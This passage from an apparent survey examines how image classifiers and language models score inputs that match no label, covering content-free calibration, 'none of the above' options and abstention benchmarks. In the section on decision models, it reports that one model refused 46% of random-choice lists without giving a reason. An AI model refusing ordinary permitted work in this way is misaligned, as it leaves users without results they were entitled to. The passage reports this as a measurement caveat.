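- **A reject class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the reject class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
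- **Outlier training.** It improved detection of most unseen classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%. Accuracy on ordinary known images also fell, unlike in most of the earlier experiments.
- **Larger networks.** Size and broader pretraining helped, but progress on difficult unseen classes was slow.

Modelling how common each input is among the known data doesn't guarantee the best separation either. In a one-dimensional example, known inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and out-of-class inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data scores inputs as more unfamiliar the further they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, scores larger values as more unfamiliar and gets a higher AUROC, 0.921, only because the out-of-class inputs in this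 example tend to be larger than the known ones.

One of the failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Every measure of uncertainty performed about as well as chance on the "striped" images from Textures, but those images often show zebras, a known class, so some of the confident answers were probably right.

A test on text has a similar flaw. The network had learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it missed over 95% of the supposedly out-of-distribution examples from a dataset called SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so high scores on its examples can be correct, and the test doesn't measure how the network handles unseen classes.

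The best reply to the general argument is that an indirect measure can still be useful. If unseen inputs usually have more widely spread scores than known ones, spread is imperfect evidence that an input is unseen. The proofs described earlier also show that no detector can succeed against every possible set of out-of-class inputs, so requiring a method to always work would rule out every method. Li and colleagues themselves accept that extensive pretraining generally improves detection.

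Users may also care more about whether they can rely on a label than about whether the input comes from an unseen class. If a classifier gives two breeds of dog nearly equal scores, it is sensible to send the photograph to a person, even though both breeds are known. A detection benchmark counts that as a false alarm, but the user avoids a likely mistake. This fits the finding that the top score and generalised entropy are among the best measures for catching misclassified inputs from known classes.

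Balachandran adds that some apparent failures come from badly built tests and disappear when the tests are corrected, as in the memos. But the corrected results also support Li and colleagues. Over 19 clean settings, a linear classifier with labelled examples of the unseen class reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. The features usually contained the information needed to separate the classes, but the detectors had no means of locating it without those examples.

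The reply is least convincing for confident errors. If a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gives a dog a score of 0.99 for "cat", the user can't tell from the spread of the scores that the class is unseen or that the label is wrong. Li and colleagues recommend methods that directly estimate how likely an input is to come from a different distribution. They concede that the most obvious method, adding a class for "anything else", often fails because it lacks representative training examples.

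## Tests on language models used as classifiers

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. It can also sort inputs into classes it was never trained to sort. The user writes a prompt containing the input and a list of labels, and the model picks one. The known classes are the labels in the prompt, so the same model can have three known classes in one request and ten in the next.

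An out-of-class input is slightly different for a language model. An image network trained on dogs, cats and trucks has had no cacti in its training data, but a language model choosing between "dog", "cat" and "truck" has almost certainly been trained on many texts about cacti, even though "cactus" is not one of its options. Few studies have published language models' scores on the test, and most of those scores are far from uniform, although this familiarity might be expected to help.

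### Scores from label words

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token a probability of coming next. To get class scores, a tester takes the probabilities of the label words, or of the letters that stand for them in a multiple-choice question, and divides each by their total. Suppose a prompt ends with a film review and the word "Sentiment:", and the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.12 and "Negative" 0.08. The total is 0.20, so the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) gets option scores from DeepSeek-v3.2 this way, then computes the highest score and the normalised entropy.

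Rescaling the label probabilities to sum to 1 discards information, much as softmax does. Probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0008 for two labels become 0.6 and 0.4, even though the model gave 99.8% of the probability to other words, which might include "neither". The scores would be the same if the model had given the two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 before rescaling.

Labels made of several tokens also cause a problem, because the probability of a whole label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long labels tend to score lower. SGLang, a program for running open models, by default picks the option with the highest average log-probability per token. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats label length as a separate source of bias and proposes a correction based on the entire label. Single-letter labels avoid the length problem, but a model may prefer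 certain letters or positions.

The scores also depend on when the tester reads them. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models gave their chosen letter a higher probability if they reasoned in writing first, especially when the letter was wrong. In one example, a model wrote a coherent but mistaken argument for a wrong letter, then gave that letter a probability of 94%. After a written argument for "C", the letter "C" is very likely to come next, so its score mostly reflects that argument.

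### The content-free input test

The best-known early test used an input with no content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a prompt with one negative and one positive review, each with its label, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. They considered equal scores for the two labels ideal, but the model gave "Positive" a score of 61.8%.

"Calibrate Before Use" interprets GPT-3's non-uniform scores on content-free inputs as label bias and identifies three causes. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and labels that are common words in ordinary text. The content-free scores depend on the prompt, so a tester has to measure them again whenever the examples or their order change.

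Zhao and colleagues corrected the bias by dividing each later score by the content-free score for the same label. Suppose "N/A" gets 0.7 for "Positive" and 0.3 for "Negative", and a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4. Division gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to about 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative" because the review's score for "Positive" is lower than the content-free score. With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. For one biased prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the best cut-off was 0.68, which gave 94% accuracy.

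The correction often raised accuracy substantially. When the largest GPT-3 model sorted news stories into four topics without any examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. When it sorted film reviews with four examples in the prompt, accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. In a few cases, the correction lowered accuracy slightly.

The choice of content-free text also affected accuracy:

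| Text used to measure the bias | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, news stories |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| Average of "N/A", a marker for a hidden word, and nothing | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| None (no correction) | 66.5% | 48.5% |

Correcting with any of these texts worked better than no correction, but on film reviews "the" gave only about a fifth of the gain that "the man." did. If all these texts were free of content, they should have worked about equally well.

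*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that "N/A", used as an empty test input, carries a label bias of its own, which grows when the tester repeats it to make a longer input. Random English words avoided this, and random words from the same kind of text as the real inputs worked much better. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a clearer failure in a task that asks whether one text follows from another. Putting "N/A" in both places pushes the model towards "entailment", the label for "follows". That answer is reasonable because the two texts are identical, so the supposedly empty input belongs to a known class.

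Batch Calibration instead estimates the bias from the average scores on a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. This avoids artificial text, but if 80% of the batch is positive, the method also removes the part of the high "Positive" average that is correct. The original correction similarly assumes that the classes are equally common. If 70% of incoming reviews are positive, a "Positive" score of 0.7 on "N/A" matches the class frequencies and needs no correction. The film reviews in the 2021 experiments were balanced, so the issue didn't arise there.

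Another objection is the extra computation. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that some systems choose new examples for every query, so they would need a new set of content-free measurements each time.

The test is now mainly of historical interest as a way to raise accuracy, but it is still useful for finding the cause of a problem. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, uses it to check whether label bias explains very lopsided predictions. *RBCorr* (2026) compares a newer correction with it.

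### Why an empty input tests less than a cactus

An empty input contains nothing to classify, so uneven scores can only come from the labels and the rest of the prompt. A meaningful input from a class not on the label list tests both label bias and whether the model responds to the mismatch between the input and those labels.

Suppose the labels are "sport", "business" and "technology", and the input is a recipe. Label bias is corrected by dividing the recipe's scores by those for a content-free input, "N/A", and rescaling them to sum to 1. If the recipe and "N/A" both get (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), label bias explains all of the unevenness, and the correction makes the recipe's scores uniform. But if the recipe gets (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), something in it, perhaps the oven instructions, has moved the model towards "technology". The correction then gives about (0.11, 0.22, 0.67) and lowers normalised entropy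 from 0.86 to 0.77, so the model becomes more confident in a wrong label.

After the correction, the content-free text always gets uniform scores, because each of its scores is divided by itself, which gives 1. A perfect result on "N/A" is therefore guaranteed and provides no evidence about recipes.

### Lists with no right choice

The most useful recent scores come from decision models, which return a probability for each item on a list instead of writing text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three: Jev (TypeSafe AI), d1 (Liquid AI) and GPT-6 Luna Decisions (OpenAI). The three tasks were choosing a software tool for a request, a passage that helps answer a question, and the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a case violated.

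Munot built lists with no correct choice in two ways. Some contained random tools or passages from elsewhere in the dataset. Others kept only the wrong choices from the original example, which are usually more plausible. The middle columns of the table give the mean top score on these lists. The last three columns give the share of answers that were "none of the above" after Munot added that option.

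| Choices in the list | Jev, top score | d1, top score | Luna, top score | Jev, "none" | d1, "none" | Luna, "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Original wrong tools | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Original wrong passages | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 84% | 88% | 79% |
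| Articles, none violated | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 37% | 7% | 17% |

Each legal list has ten articles, so the uniform score is 0.1. The mean top score is 0.87, so mean normalised entropy can't exceed 0.29. Most of the lists of original wrong passages have eight items, which makes the uniform score 0.125, and the mean top scores on these lists are about five times that.

These averages leave out refusals. Luna refused 14,420 of the 31,435 lists of random choices (46%), returning neither scores nor a reason. The lists it answered may have contained unusually plausible choices, so its averages on random lists aren't comparable with those of the other two models, which refused nothing. The 31,435 also include lists with "none of the above", which Luna may have refused less often. When Munot resent one refused request with that choice added, Luna answered it.

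Munot also ran a test in which uniform scores are clearly right. He gave each model five copies of the same correct choice, identical except for a random name, so each copy should have scored 0.2. The average gap between the highest and lowest scores was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, 37 to 77 for d1 and 51 to 79 for Luna. d1 and Luna usually picked the first copy.

A high top score on a list with no right choice can come partly from the order of the list. Testers can check this by rotating the list so that every choice appears once in every position. If the high score stays in the same position as the choices rotate, the model has a position bias, and if it follows one choice, the content of that choice is responsible. Averaging each choice's scores over all rotations would also make the scores more uniform, as averaging an ensemble does.

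The interface can affect the measurement in smaller ways too. Jev and Luna round their scores to two decimals. A score of 0.004 becomes 0, which makes KL(u‖p) infinite, so entropy or the top score is a safer measure. Jev also returns a separate confidence value, which *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives as

$$c = \frac{\max_k p_k - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

The value of c is 0 when the scores are uniform and 1 when one label receives the entire score. A top score of 0.83 among ten choices gives c = 0.81, so a tester who confuses the two will get slightly wrong results.

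### Adding "none of the above"

Munot's models gave random passages mean top scores of 0.49 to 0.71 when "none of the above" was not among the labels, and picked it every time when it was. The models could evidently respond to the mismatch between the passages and the other labels, but the original list had no label for it. This supports giving classifiers a reject class, which for a language model takes only an extra line in the prompt instead of new training.

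The extra line helped much less with the legal cases. These inputs resemble the known classes, because each case involves a plausible complaint under one of the articles. The model has to judge that no violation occurred, so a wrong answer may be a mistake about the law.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. They replaced the right option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. When they replaced a wrong option instead, accuracy stayed close to normal.

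Tam and colleagues also measured the probability that GPT-4o-mini gave to its chosen letter. It fell by only 0.03 on average when the right option was replaced, which suggests that losing that option barely affected the model's confidence. This is weak evidence about how the model spread probability across the options, because it wrote out its reasoning first and the average includes questions on which it correctly chose "none of the above".

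The wording of the "none of the above" option mattered somewhat. GPT-4o-mini got 37.6% right when the option was "Answer not found" and 49.4% when it was worded to mean that none of the options was correct. Training helped more. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on pairs of right and wrong answers, including answers to questions with the new option. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Part of the gain probably came from the model choosing the option more often whether or not it was correct.

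### Written refusals

A model can refuse in words while its option scores remain very uneven. Suppose none of the options A to D is right, and the model gives 0.90 to "None" as the first word of its reply, 0.095 to "A" and 0.005 to the other three letters together. The user will usually get a refusal, but rescaling the four letter scores to sum to 1 gives "A" a score of 0.95. Another model might give each letter 0.25, so that its scores are uniform but it names a wrong option every time. The first model is better for a person reading the replies, even though a program that reads only option scores would do better with the second.

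Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, measured refusals on mathematics questions with ten options. They removed the right option and told the models to abstain if no valid option remained. They also said that a wrong choice would lose a point and abstaining would lose none. Before the main comparison, they excluded questions on which a remaining option might be correct, for example because it was the right answer written in another form. The table covers five of the nine models.

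| Model | Accuracy with the right option | Abstained without it | Chose a wrong option on questions it had reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 89.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The last column is the most informative because it covers questions that each model answered correctly in every repeated run with the full list of options. The errors there are therefore probably not due to missing knowledge. Qwen3-8B's good result is somewhat less certain, because only 77% of its responses were usable when the list lacked the right option.

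Telling the models that the list might contain no valid option reduced errors considerably. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, errors on reliably solved questions fell from 31.2% with the penalty alone to 9.1% with that instruction. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. Kim and Jung don't treat this as a controlled comparison, but it fits the smaller losses that Tam and colleagues found in mathematics, where a model that has calculated an answer can check whether it is on the list.

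These results count only the models' answers, so they don't show whether a model that wrongly picked "C" gave it a probability of 0.3 or 0.99. The same is true of *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), which used questions with two wrong options and found that larger models objected more often. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) comes closest to the test on image classifiers, because it left the true label out of ordinary text classification tasks. The models still tended to pick a listed label, but this finding is also about answers, not probabilities.

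Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option lets every option score low, but models can still make confident mistakes. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found that when models mistook a wrong option for a true one, their confidence was 83.6% to 99.4% of their confidence in correct options.

Sometimes a tester can't get scores. SGLang's scoring methods work only with models it runs itself, and according to its documentation, it handles services such as OpenAI's differently because of limits in their interfaces. If a service returns only text, a tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers. A hundred repeats will roughly distinguish a score of 0.3 from one of 0.9, but they won't measure scores near 0.01 well.

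### Images with no matching label

Models that accept both images and text face the same problem, and a mismatch can arise in more ways. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of mismatch. The answer options may be relevant but omit the right answer, the options may all be unrelated to the question, or the question may not fit the image. For a photograph of a cactus and the question "Which plant is this?", the options might be only other plants in the first case and only days of the week in the second. The second case resembles a far out-of-class input because no option is plausible.

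A model that always abstains would get every unsolvable question right, so the benchmark pairs each one with a solvable version. *Dr. No* (2026) uses the benchmark to test a way of making models abstain. It reports accuracy on each version and "dual accuracy", which counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one.

*VisionTrap* (2025) used surreal images with questions that have no answer. When the prompt included options, the model LLaVA failed to abstain in 99% of cases and mostly chose the first option. This suggests a position bias, as with Munot's identical copies, though rotating the options would be a better check. Adding "none of the above" is a common remedy here too. *CLIP-UP* (2025) describes it as a change to the prompt and instead proposes adding a small component to detect unanswerable questions.

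A model that answers in free text can also give a name outside the list, even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, GPT-4o received the ImageNet class names and 625 photographs, and for 23 of them it wrote a name that wasn't on the list. The photographs came from listed classes, so this didn't test inputs that no label fits, but it does show a kind of answer that rescaled label scores would hide.

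The results for images without a matching label are all counts of answers, so they don't measure how evenly such models spread their scores over the labels. LLaVA's 99% could come from a model that is fully confident or from one that gives the options almost equal scores, with a slight preference for the first.

### What fine-tuned models fall back to

Developers usually fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on examples of the answers they want. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning can determine the scores on questions the model can't answer. On unfamiliar inputs, image and text classifiers tend to drift towards a constant prediction that reflects their whole training set. The fine-tuned language models' predictions instead reflected the answers to fine-tuning questions that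 were unfamiliar to the original model.

The main experiment used Llama 2 7B and MMLU questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if the original model, prompted with a few examples, gave the right answer a probability below a threshold. The researchers prepared two training sets. In the first, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the right answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

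On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's scores approached 0.25 for each letter, and the second's approached 0.5 for B and 0.5 for C, a distribution with a normalised entropy of only 0.5. These limits are the best constant predictions for the unfamiliar questions in each model's training data. Uniform scores on unfamiliar questions can therefore come from balanced answer letters in the fine-tuning data.

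In another experiment, which used trivia questions with written answers, Kang and colleagues changed the target answer to "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions. The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead changed the same number of target answers on randomly chosen questions, the frequency of the reply no longer depended on familiarity.

Training by reward gave a similar result. A correct letter earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so blind guessing among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for it. The reward doesn't require uniform scores, because always answering "A" earns the same average as guessing evenly if each letter is correct equally often. Log loss does favour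 uniform scores in that case.

Kang and colleagues plotted average scores with bars showing their variation, but an average near 0.25 can include some confident answers to individual questions. The experiments also used one fairly small model from 2023. More importantly, every multiple-choice question included the right answer, though the model lacked the knowledge to find it. Recognising that no option is right is a different task, and the experiments didn't measure scores on questions of that kind.
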